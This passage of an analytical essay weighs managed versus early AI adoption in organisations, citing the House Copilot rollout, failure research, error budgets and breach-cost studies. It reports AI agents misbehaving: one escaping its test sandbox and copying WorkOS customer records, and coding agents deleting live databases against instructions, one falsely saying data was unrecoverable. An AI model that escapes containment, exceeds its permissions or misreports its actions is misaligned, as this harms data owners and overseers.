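A direct test of the managed approach would count unapproved use before and after an organisation supplied a tool. The Ipsos survey of March 2026 offers an indirect clue. Among people who used an AI service from their employer for work, a quarter said they also used a personal one. The rest said they did not, which is encouraging, but some of them might never have used a personal tool anyway.

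The US House of Representatives moved from a ban to managed use within two years. In June 2023 it allowed staff limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT and banned the free one. In March 2024 it banned the commercial version of Microsoft's Copilot. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes the House's cybersecurity office, which feared "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". The House's chief administrative officer, who runs its support services, told staff that her office would remove Copilot from all House Windows devices and block it there. Her office promised to evaluate a government version when Microsoft released one.

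The House kept reviewing AI tools while the ban was in place. According to FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025), a working group tested ChatGPT with dozens of offices during a review of more than two years. A House-wide AI policy took effect on 28 August 2024. The Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) says any staff member can suggest a tool under the policy. ExecutiveGov explains that the chief administrative officer then assesses the tool and the committee approves it for defined uses.

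In September 2025, about eighteen months after the ban, the House announced it would offer staff up to 6,000 Copilot licences for a year. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the service had "heightened legal and data protections" and could connect to staff email and files. Technical staff had been testing it since June, and early adopters and leadership staff came next. By 17 December, 150 members' offices had licences, according to the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), and every House office became eligible in January. Supporters of blocking can also claim this as a success, because the House kept out a product it considered unsafe and later admitted one with stronger protections.

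By August 2026, staff were using roughly half the licences, and the House had extended the deal. The Washington Post found that Copilot was clearly less useful than its public rivals in one respect. It was set up to refuse political requests, including any request to criticise a party or politician, although many congressional staff routinely write such criticism. That may help explain the unused licences, but so may the availability of other approved tools. In *Can Congress Use AI?*, an interview with Tews (2026), Wilson explained that the House had also approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by June. Staff who ignored Copilot were therefore not necessarily using a forbidden tool.

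Some staff still used AI in ways that would worry a security team. One Republican aide exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts to a personal Claude account, which he used to keep track of his dealings with reporters. He knew he wasn't supposed to enter constituents' data but admitted he didn't know all the rules. Most of the staff The Washington Post interviewed didn't know them either, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had formally disciplined someone for breaking them. A former senior staffer called his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude a "free-for-all".

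The House bought a protected product and introduced it in stages, but did much less to explain or enforce its rules. Microsoft began training staff in February 2026, a month after every office became eligible. In March, Wilson told the subcommittee that at every training session she gave, staff said they were unsure what the House permitted. Without a count of unapproved use before and after the rollout, the interviews can't show whether Copilot reduced it, but they do show that supplying approved tools didn't end it. Before the House offered Copilot to everyone, the researcher Samuel Hammond told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that staff used AI daily regardless of official policy, though that was an outsider's impression.

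The Senate lets its offices use chatbots such as ChatGPT, but McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported in September that they were not authorised to use more advanced AI tools. Some members have gone further and banned AI in their own offices. One House press secretary, whose office limits AI more tightly than most, complained that other offices had an unfair advantage because they could produce opinion articles faster. She had recently caught her own assistant using AI against the office's policy.

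## The case for tolerating early mistakes

Caution can slow work down, as the House press secretary who envied other offices their faster articles complained. People who favour early adoption take that drawback seriously. They accept that staff will make mistakes with AI tools and that some of these will do harm. But they expect a company that starts now with a few users to suffer less harm in the end than one that waits and then gives a tool to everybody. They have much in common with supporters of managed use. The main difference is that a managed programme tries to get its controls right before staff receive a tool, whereas early adopters start with basic controls and use the first problems to work out which others they need.

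### The argument and what it covers

The argument has five premises:

1. Some faults appear only when people use a tool for real work.
2. Early use is small, so the faults that appear early are cheap.
3. Lessons from early faults lower the rate of later, larger ones.
4. Delay has a cost.
5. Punishing mistakes drives them out of sight, and then nobody learns from them.

If all five are true, a company should let a small group start early and count some mistakes as part of the price.

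The first premise is the easiest to support. Microsoft's rule for confidential emails failed only in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, while customers were relying on it. Few people approving a coding agent would have thought to ask whether it might create a public repository to share a screenshot.

The second and third premises are in tension. A small trial limits the harm from mistakes because it exposes little, but for the same reason it may miss the faults that matter most. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 requests, a trial of 1,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of producing it, while a million requests at full scale would produce about 100. The argument needs evidence that early mistakes stay small and that organisations learn from them.

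"Tolerating" a mistake here means expecting it, limiting it, reporting it and repairing it. Suppose an employee in a trial asks an assistant about her team's budget, and it shows her a colleague's salary. The company had expected mistakes like this, so it had given the assistant to only 30 people. She reports the answer the same day, and nobody disciplines her for seeing it. The company corrects the permissions on the folder containing the salary, then looks for other folders with the same fault.

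Tolerating early mistakes does not mean excusing an employee who uploads patient records to a personal account after her employer has told her not to, or a manager who connects an agent to the live payment system because its first week went well. The company still has to tell people whose data has leaked. If the same mistake happens again a month later, the company has failed to fix it.

### Trial and error

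The general case for learning from small mistakes owes a lot to Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who wrote about the risks of chemicals and nuclear power. In April 1979, just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, he defended his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979). He developed the idea in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*.

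Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. In trial and error, people try something, see what goes wrong and correct it. In trial without error, nobody may try anything until someone guarantees that it will do no harm. In the Social Thought interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, he conceded that trial and error hurts people, but said it also produces knowledge that they can't get any other way. He pointed out that good and bad effects usually come from the same thing. A rule against all harm would forbid chlorine in drinking water because it forms a weak carcinogen, even though it also prevents much more dangerous diseases.

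*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, quotes its advice to "sample the unknown in small doses" so that people stay in practice at coping with surprises. It also describes what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks. For example, one team in a company might lose a week's work to a faulty agent, and the other teams would then know to keep backups.

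Wildavsky thought people should prevent some dangers rather than rely on trial and error. He told Social Thought that this applies when they know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that isn't worse than the danger itself. Some AI risks nearly meet this test, such as the loss of a customer list that someone pastes into a personal account. His theory gives a company no reason to let staff do this and see what happens. It better supports trying out an agent on suppliers' unusual invoices, for example, because nobody can predict all the results.

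Wildavsky thought that backups and competing companies make a system safer by spreading the risk, but Short points out that this works only if the parts fail independently. Many companies now run their AI trials on products from the same few suppliers, so one flaw can affect all of them at once.

The other problem is fairness. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who received which. Short doubts that vague future benefits will reassure people harmed by "the errors of others". The New South Wales flood victims, for example, never agreed to help an agency learn. A company that wants to experiment can partly answer this objection by making sure that it, not its customers, bears the likely losses.

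### Intelligent failures and blame

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, offers a more practical guide to which mistakes deserve tolerance. Her *Strategies for Learning from Failure* (2011) distinguishes three kinds of failure. A preventable failure happens in routine work, usually because someone departs from a known procedure. A complex failure happens when several small faults combine in a way nobody has seen before. An intelligent failure is the disappointing result of a sensible experiment. Her example is the design firm IDEO, which tested a new strategy service on one small project for a mattress company without announcing it publicly. The project failed, IDEO changed its approach, and the service later brought in more than a third of the firm's revenue.

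In *Intelligent Failures vs. Costly Mistakes*, Edmondson (2023) calls a failure intelligent if it takes place in new territory, pursues a goal, follows from a hypothesis and is as small as possible. If someone has already worked out how to get the result, she says, people should use that method.

Suppose a finance team gives an agent read-only access to last year's paid invoices to look for bills the company paid twice. The agent flags hundreds of legitimate payments because one supplier charges every branch the same amount each month. This trial passes all four tests. The team lost a few hours but learned that matching charges in its invoices aren't always duplicates, which an AI vendor could not have told it.

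The New South Wales upload fails at least two of the tests. The danger of putting personal data into a private chatbot account was well known by 2025, and testing what ChatGPT could do with a spreadsheet did not require health information about real flood victims. The Vercel employee who clicked "Allow All" also took a bigger risk than a trial required. IMD's *Right kind of wrong* quotes Edmondson as saying, "We don't want people to be foolish." Her work is a poor defence of most of the serious leaks caused by staff, because they were preventable failures.

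Edmondson's work gives stronger support to the fifth premise, about punishment. She asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. Psych Safety's *Strategies for Learning from Failure* rightly warns that these are executives' estimates, not measurements. But Edmondson also found large differences between hospital units in how willing nurses were to speak up about errors, and traced them to how the units' managers reacted. At Ford in 2006, the new chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked managers to mark their reports green, yellow or red. They all chose green, although the company had lost billions of dollars the year before. When one manager finally reported a serious problem, Mulally applauded, and the others soon began reporting theirs.

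An employee who has pasted a contract into the wrong chatbot faces a similar choice. If she expects discipline, she may say nothing and delete the conversation, which is the company's best record of what leaked. Many executives want to discipline staff for using shadow AI, and many staff already prefer not to mention that they use it.

Still, Edmondson thinks that deliberately breaking a rule deserves blame, and a lot of shadow AI use breaks rules, even if people mean well. A company could treat employees who promptly report their own leaks more leniently than those who hide them. That would let it keep the rule and still find out about leaks.

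### Error budgets

Some companies agree in advance on a numerical limit for failure, called an error budget, and stop making further changes once they reach it. Engineers at Google developed the idea for running online services. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a speaker from Google explains that the company doesn't aim for 100% reliability because each further improvement takes far more resources than the last and slows other work, while users notice less and less difference.

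If a team sets a target of 99.9% for a service that should always be available, the service may fail for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days, whether the cause is a faulty update or a risky experiment. The team can also count failed requests instead of minutes. Real Python's *error budget* gives the example of a service that receives a million requests. At 99.9%, 1,000 of them may fail, so 420 failures use 42% of the budget.

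Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks stops releasing changes. Real Python notes that the rule makes exceptions for the most urgent problems and for security fixes. Google says the halt gives the team permission to work only on reliability for a while and is not a punishment.

Google's *Implementing SLOs* lists four conditions for using an error budget. Everyone with a stake in the service approves the target, the people running it agree that they can meet it, the organisation commits in writing to act on the budget, and there is a way to revise the target. Without the written commitment, a manager who wants a new feature can argue that this month is an exception.

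Halting a rollout can also cause problems. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if programmers keep writing new features during a release freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and cause a series of failures when releases resume. A company that pauses an AI rollout could have a similar problem if it later gives the tool to everyone on the waiting list on the same day.

Error budgets suit outages because one minute of failure is much like another, and an outage ends. AI mistakes vary far more. If an assistant gives a million answers, tolerating errors in 0.1% of them means accepting 1,000 bad answers. A company could probably tolerate 1,000 wrong meeting times, but not 1,000 disclosures of employees' medical records. It can sensibly keep a budget for mistakes it can reverse and set the budget for leaks of its most sensitive data at zero. A single leak would then be enough to stop the rollout, though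 a zero budget can't guarantee that no leak will happen.

### The UK financial regulator

At least one regulator has promised some tolerance. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told a banking conference in December 2025 that the regulator would not "come after you every time something goes wrong". According to Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025), he argued that AI changes every three to six months, too fast for detailed rules, and that Britain needs to adopt it quickly because its productivity is weak. Scott (2025), a director at a communications agency, took him to mean that mistakes are inevitable and that how firms respond matters most.

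*AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), from the law firm BCLP, quotes the FCA's commitment to intervene only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". Taken literally, this would spare a bank that made a serious mistake and repaired it promptly. Supporters of tolerance draw the same distinction between making a mistake and failing to repair it. But the FCA made this commitment in a remark at a conference, so it is not binding in the way a rule would be.

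Firms' existing duties have not changed either. They must still avoid foreseeable harm to consumers, and BCLP says that delegating a decision to an algorithm does not reduce their liability. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) predicts that most AI enforcement will be for breaches of these duties. The FCA says it plans no extra rules for AI because its current ones already reduce many of the risks. Its position does not bind the UK's data protection regulator, which enforces privacy law separately.

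The FCA kept to this approach in 2026. In a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) described a strategy of "rebalancing risk" but insisted that accountability had to remain clear. In July the FCA published the Mills Review, which it had commissioned to study how AI could change retail finance. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the rules on consumer protection and on senior managers' personal accountability will stay as they are. A bank manager who approves a trial is therefore still accountable for it.

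### When early mistakes are worth their cost

The second, third and fourth premises can be combined in a comparison of two average costs. A company that starts early may have an incident during the trial and another at full scale. A company that waits avoids the trial, but it bears the cost of delay and then starts at full scale without experience. Starting early is cheaper when:

a·l + q·L < D + p·L

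Subtracting q·L from both sides gives:

a·l < D + (p − q)·L

The table defines the terms and gives two examples. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Chance of an incident during early use | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| l | Loss from an early incident | $50,000 | $5 million |
| D | Cost of delay | $0 | $0 |
| p | Chance of a full-scale incident without early experience | 0.10 | 0.10 |
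| q | Chance of a full-scale incident with early experience | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| L | Loss from a full-scale incident | $5 million | $5 million |

In the first example, early incidents cost 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000 on average, while experience saves (0.10 − 0.06) × $5 million = $200,000. The condition holds easily, even though delay costs nothing.

In the second example, an early incident does as much damage as a full-scale one, perhaps because the company gave its first ten users access to the whole customer database. The average early cost is 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million, but experience saves only $200,000. The condition fails, so the company should wait or choose a safer trial. With the other numbers unchanged, the condition holds only if an early incident costs less than about $667,000.

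The company controls l more than any other part of the formula, because it chooses which data and powers the first users get. When l is small, the argument also depends much less on how well the company learns. In the first example, experience only has to reduce the chance of a full-scale incident from 10% to just under 9.7%. But if a smooth trial makes people careless and the chance rises to 12% (q = 0.12), the average loss rises by $100,000. Starting early would then make sense only if delay cost more than $115,000.

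An average also doesn't show how severe a single incident could be. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $5 million shouldn't treat a 10% chance of that loss as equivalent to a certain loss of $500,000. Both l and L should include customers' losses, or the company will find risks worth taking mainly because other people bear them. The formula assumes that the company will eventually adopt the tool, so it omits the option value of learning that adoption would be a mistake.

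### What delay costs

Supporters of early adoption often argue that a company needs time to benefit from a new technology. Economists describe a productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls while a company reorganises its work around the technology and then rises above its starting level.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found this pattern in US manufacturing, using large Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. They scored each plant on its use of AI. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between plants, had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs). Using a method meant to isolate the effect of AI itself, they estimated a loss of about 44%, but this figure applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had the right expertise.

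Early adopters that survived grew faster on average over time. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Older plants suffered most of the early losses. McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play." McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to giving up management practices that had worked well.

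If every company has to go through a productivity dip after adopting AI, starting sooner ends the dip sooner, but a company that waits may get better tools and have a shallower dip. The study by McElheran and colleagues doesn't show that early starters do better than late ones would. The researchers couldn't observe the exact year in which each plant adopted AI, and their data cover industrial systems from before ChatGPT. The losses they found came from disrupted production, not security incidents, so they are little help in estimating the size of security losses.

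*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output, measured as pull requests per developer, rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company reached its target only in the tenth month, although it did not limit spending on AI tools.

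The order to double output had little effect by itself. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew as they used it more. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimate that adopting and using AI raised output by 46%. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in everyone's output at the same time, and they can't tell how much of that rise AI caused. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, this may be because productive people use AI more.

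This supports the view that a company can't get the full benefit of a tool on the day it approves it. But the average developer's gain was already 32% three months after starting and only 41% after nine. A company that starts a year late may therefore catch up on most of the average gain within a few months, though it would lose a year of extra output.

As output grew, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, as automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. With fewer people reading the code, the early mistakes that the company is supposed to learn from could also be noticed less often.

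More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With the full range of AI tools, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and releases (versions packaged for others to use) by only 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

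Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. If AI can't replace that work, even an unlimited supply of code produces only a limited increase in releases. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, so the figures may not carry over to an internal project.

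Whether an early start is worthwhile can depend on how the company measures output. Take the second example above, in which early incidents cost $1.5 million on average and experience saves $200,000. Suppose the company values a year of its programmers' output at $1 million and is considering a year's delay. If it assumes that output would rise by 180%, as commits did, then D is $1.8 million, the right side of the condition is $2 million, and it should start early. If it assumes a rise of only 30%, as with releases, then D is $300,000, the right side is $500,000, and it should wait. Releases are probably closer to what the company wants, and it should also subtract the price of the tools from D.

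### Learning from other companies' mistakes

A company can also learn from other people's mistakes, for example by studying Samsung's leaks or the Vercel breach. A company that waits while others have the accidents will therefore face a lower risk than the p in the formula.

Call this lower risk r. The condition for starting early becomes:

a·l < D + (r − q)·L

In the first example, suppose that studying other companies' incidents would reduce the chance of a full-scale incident from 10% to 7%, while first-hand experience would reduce it to 6%. The extra percentage point is worth $50,000, more than the $15,000 average cost of early incidents. If studying other companies' incidents reduced the chance to 6.2%, first-hand experience would be worth only $10,000 more, and the company should wait. Learning from other companies therefore weakens the case for early adoption considerably, but the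 case can still hold when early mistakes are very cheap.

First-hand experience is most useful for learning facts specific to the company, such as which of its folders have the wrong permissions. It can't learn these from published incidents. Experience may also spread within a company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had 40% higher labour productivity if they belonged to a firm that used AI elsewhere. That figure again comes from their method for isolating cause, and it measures output rather than safety, but it gives a large company some reason to adopt AI at one site first.

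The public record of mistakes is also incomplete. Edmondson observes that people in many organisations hide any failure they can if it seems unlikely to do immediate or obvious harm. Glow did not name the companies whose screenshots it found. Rathi said in June that some risks are too widely spread for any one firm or regulator to see fully, and urged his audience to share more information. He also promised a publication later in the year on good and poor uses of AI.

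Wildavsky worried about free riders, and if every company waited for others to adopt AI first, there would be no lessons to learn. This gives an industry or a regulator a better reason to tolerate early mistakes than it gives a single company, which can wait while thousands of others go ahead.

The objection also limits which mistakes supporters of early adoption can ask a company to tolerate. By Edmondson's tests, an intelligent failure has to happen in new territory, so a company can excuse fewer mistakes as more are published. Samsung's engineers could plausibly say in March 2023 that nobody had warned them about ChatGPT, but the New South Wales contractor could not plausibly say the same two years later.

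## Whether early mistakes are small, visible and reversible

Tolerating early mistakes makes sense only if they do little damage. In the comparison of average costs, starting early stopped being worthwhile once an incident in the trial did too much damage. The damage stays limited if the mistake is small, if somebody notices it quickly, or if the company can undo it. Some AI mistakes meet all three conditions, but some of the most common, such as pasting customer data into a personal account, can meet none.

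### What breaches cost

The best-known figures on the size of losses come from a yearly study of data breaches. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the study, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the interviews. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon spoke to 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, and estimated what each breach cost in investigation, notification, repair and lost business. IBM (2026) announced the results of the next round in July. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) examines that round's findings on AI in detail.

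| Measure | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations | 600 | 602 |
| When the breaches happened | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Organisations reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Organisations reporting a breach of their own AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
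| Of those, lacking proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Organisations with no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |

Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so the table compares two groups and does not follow any company over time.

The 43% is a share of breached organisations, although Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes it as a share of security incidents. IBM's 2025 report includes the question behind that year's figure, which was whether "your organization" had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. Of the respondents, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. The 43% is the equivalent figure for 2026, and ComplexDiscovery gives it as a share of the sample, so about 259 of the 602 organisations reported at least one such incident. An organisation could also answer yes to the question as worded even if shadow AI had nothing to do with the breach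 that put it in the study.

For 2025, IBM reported that breaches involving shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the overall average, and that breaches at organisations with a lot of shadow AI cost $670,000 more than at those with little or none.

For 2026, breaches involving shadow AI cost $400,000 more than the average. This understates the difference, because the average includes those same breaches. If 43% of breaches cost $5.39 million each and all breaches together averaged $4.99 million, the remaining 57% must have averaged:

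(4.99 − 0.43 × 5.39) ÷ 0.57 ≈ $4.69 million

The difference is then about $700,000, but shadow AI may not have caused it. A company with poor oversight of its data would probably have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches.

The $6 million in many headlines about the 2026 study is the average cost of malicious attacks in which the attacker used AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice. A company can suffer such an attack without having adopted AI itself. ComplexDiscovery puts the figure at $6.04 million, against $5.03 million for malicious attacks without AI. It is easy to confuse with the overall average. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reported $6 million as the new overall average and $4.99 million as the previous year's.

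The finding on access controls is more useful to a company planning a trial. By itself, the 92% could mean only that hardly anyone has such controls. But IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 40% of all the breached organisations used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. If the two questions measured the same thing, only about half of the organisations whose AI had not been breached lacked controls:

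(0.60 − 0.21 × 0.92) ÷ 0.79 ≈ 51%

This fits the view that ordinary precautions prevent some breaches, although organisations that take them probably take others too.

The share of organisations with no governance policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. The share with a finished policy therefore fell, even though more organisations had started one.

### Why the studies can't show how risky adoption is

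Every organisation in both studies had suffered a breach. To know whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, researchers would also have to study organisations that had not suffered one.

Suppose 2% of all companies have a breach in a given year, and 43% of those report a shadow AI incident. The effect of shadow AI then depends on how common such incidents are among companies in general:

| Share of all companies with a shadow AI incident | Breach rate among companies with one | Breach rate among companies without one |
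|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 43% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 3.8% |

In the first row, companies with shadow AI incidents are three times as likely to have a breach as those without. In the second row they are equally likely, and in the third they are a third as likely. IBM's 43% is compatible with all three. For the same reason, the jump from 20% to 43% might only reflect more employees everywhere using AI, or security teams getting better at spotting it.

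The $4.99 million average is also a poor guide to the cost of a typical early mistake, because Ponemon leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in its 2025 study ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records. The New South Wales spreadsheet held information about 2,031 people, so at one record per person it would have been too small to include, even though it occupied an agency for months. A single contract pasted into a chatbot is far smaller. Because the largest breaches are also left out, the average excludes the losses most likely to ruin a company.

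IBM's 2025 figures, which include only breaches above a certain size, show that honest mistakes can be expensive, though less so than attacks. Breaches caused by an insider's error cost an average of $3.62 million, compared with $4.80 million for those that started with phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving access.

### How long mistakes stay hidden

A company can learn from an early mistake only if it finds out about it. Organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A three-month trial could therefore end with no known breach, even if one had begun in the first week and might not be discovered for another three months. Breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for quicker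 ones, though part of that gap may be because bigger breaches take longer to resolve.

These averages include only detected breaches. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* reports on a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals by the security company Check Point, in which 24% could not confirm whether they had experienced an AI-related incident because they lacked visibility. The 54% in the title is less alarming than it sounds because Check Point counted unauthorised AI use in itself as an incident.

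Some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. If an agent deletes a database, the application that depends on it stops working and customers complain. But nothing stops working when an employee leaks a customer list, because the original is still in place. A manager who judges a trial by reported problems will therefore hear about most outages but may miss most leaks.

### The WorkOS incident

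WorkOS sells software that handles logins and access permissions for other companies' applications, so it knows more about controlling access than most firms do. It still took five days to notice an intruder in October 2026. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher was testing an AI agent's hacking ability with a program called ARTEX when the agent escaped from its isolated test environment. On 25 October it got into an internal WorkOS tool that staff used to look up customer accounts, and on 30 October it copied records in bulk. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system connected to the tool only after the copying had finished.

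WorkOS blames the intrusion on four gaps in the tool's security. Anyone on the internet could reach the tool, although it should have been private. It accepted a predictable credential meant only for programmers' own computers. It did not limit how quickly someone could request records, and WorkOS's monitoring failed to detect the intrusion early enough. WorkOS had already moved most internal tools to a newer platform with better safeguards, but not this one. The company's own adoption of AI did not cause the intrusion. Any old internal program could have had the same faults, and so could a new one that an employee asks an agent to write.

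WorkOS might never have learned who was responsible if the researcher had not come forward after it announced the incident on 2 November. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher said they had deleted the data and had not shared it. If that is right, the harm may go no further, but WorkOS can't check everywhere a copy might exist.

This experiment harmed WorkOS and its customers, not the person who ran it. WorkOS had to investigate, replace credentials and notify customers. Those customers lost control of names, phone numbers, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from their Slack conversations. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) warned them that criminals can use such details to make a fraudulent request look genuine. The customers had not agreed to the test and learned little from it that they could use. A company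 that tries out an AI tool on its customers' data exposes them in the same way, even if the trial does the company itself little harm.

IBM's averages leave out most of this harm because they exclude costs to the people whose data leaked. Organisations also pass on some of their own costs. In the 2025 study, 45% said they had raised prices because of the breach.

### Two deleted databases

In the two best-known cases of an AI agent deleting a company's live database, the owners got their data back.

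In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-English requests. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. By Lemkin's public account, the agent also told him that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate the databases that agents use for development from the live ones.

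The second case came closer to disaster. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* (2026), on 24 April 2026 the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Using an access token with broad permissions, the agent deleted a storage volume containing the live database at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

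An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's entire database in nine seconds and wiped the backups with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, calls these "volume-level backups" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Backups that disappear along with the volume can help if somebody damages a few records, but not if an agent deletes the whole volume. Some of Crane's customers had used the software for five years and could not operate without it.

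PocketOS still had another backup, but it was three months old. Botcrawl reports that the company had to start from that copy and reconstruct customers' records from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. A company that backs up its database every night loses at most a day of changes, but a rental firm that goes back three months probably loses most of its upcoming bookings.

Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full. Railway's several layers of backups saved PocketOS, rather than PocketOS's own backups. Railway has since changed its system to delay deletions requested by a program, so that customers have time to cancel a mistake.

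Both mistakes proved reversible because the hosting company had a copy that the agent had not destroyed. But neither customer could count on that beforehand, and both first heard that their data was gone for good. Crane's account of the crisis covers 30 hours, and the rental firms lost that time even though the database was restored.

The PocketOS deletion is also a counterexample to the premise that early use is small. A single agent was working on a test task, yet one failure could have damaged the company's entire business. The token's permissions determined how far the damage could spread, so limiting the trial to one programmer would have made no difference.

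### Losses that a backup can't restore

Backups can restore missing data, but they don't help after a leak, when someone else has a copy. IBM's figures suggest that shadow AI often causes leaks. In IBM's 2025 study, 65% of breaches involving shadow AI compromised customers' personal information, compared with 53% of all breaches. For intellectual property, such as designs and source code, the shares were 40% and 33%. In 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, 49% of shadow AI incidents led to the loss or compromise of data, 42% disrupted operations, and about one in five led to a regulatory fine.

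A company can replace leaked passwords and keys, as Vercel told its customers to do, but it can't replace a customer's date of birth or medical history. If someone has already used a leaked password to copy a customer list, changing the password doesn't undo that.

Error budgets suit outages better than leaks partly because companies often discover leaks late. A team can count minutes of downtime as they happen and stop making changes the same day. If a company takes six months to discover a leak, its budget for leaks will look unspent all that time, even though it has run out. The four-week period in Google's example policy is also too short for leaks, since a leaked date of birth is as useful to a fraudster in the fifth week as in the first.

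The lack of a recorded leak doesn't mean that a company can tolerate more mistakes, so it should not give an AI tool more data for that reason alone.

### Faster attackers

Some mistakes do no harm until an attacker finds them. A password may sit unnoticed in a public repository, or an internal tool may be open to the internet for months before anyone tries the address. The company has until then to fix the mistake, and attackers who use AI are probably shortening that time.

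Attackers are increasingly using AI agents in real intrusions, according to reports by Google and the security companies Wiz and CrowdStrike that WorkOS cited in its first notice. These agents can carry out a sequence of steps automatically, choosing each one based on how the target responds. WorkOS warns that this lets attackers work faster and reach more targets when a company has left an application exposed or had its passwords stolen. Ordinary precautions can still stop some of these attacks. In WorkOS's case, blocking access to the tool from the public internet would have kept the agent out.

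A simple model gives an idea of what speed does. Suppose attackers need T days on average to find a particular mistake, and are equally likely to find it on each day that it remains. If the company takes t days to correct it, the chance that attackers get there first is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

where e is about 2.718. If attackers take 60 days on average and the company takes five, the chance is 8%. If attackers become ten times as fast and take six days, it rises to 57%. To bring it back to 8%, the company would have to correct the mistake in half a day. In other words, its repairs have to speed up as much as the attackers do.

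The numbers are invented, although five days is also how long the agent had access to WorkOS's tool before anyone noticed. Real attackers don't search at a constant rate. They may scan the whole internet for one weakness within hours of hearing about it and ignore another for years.

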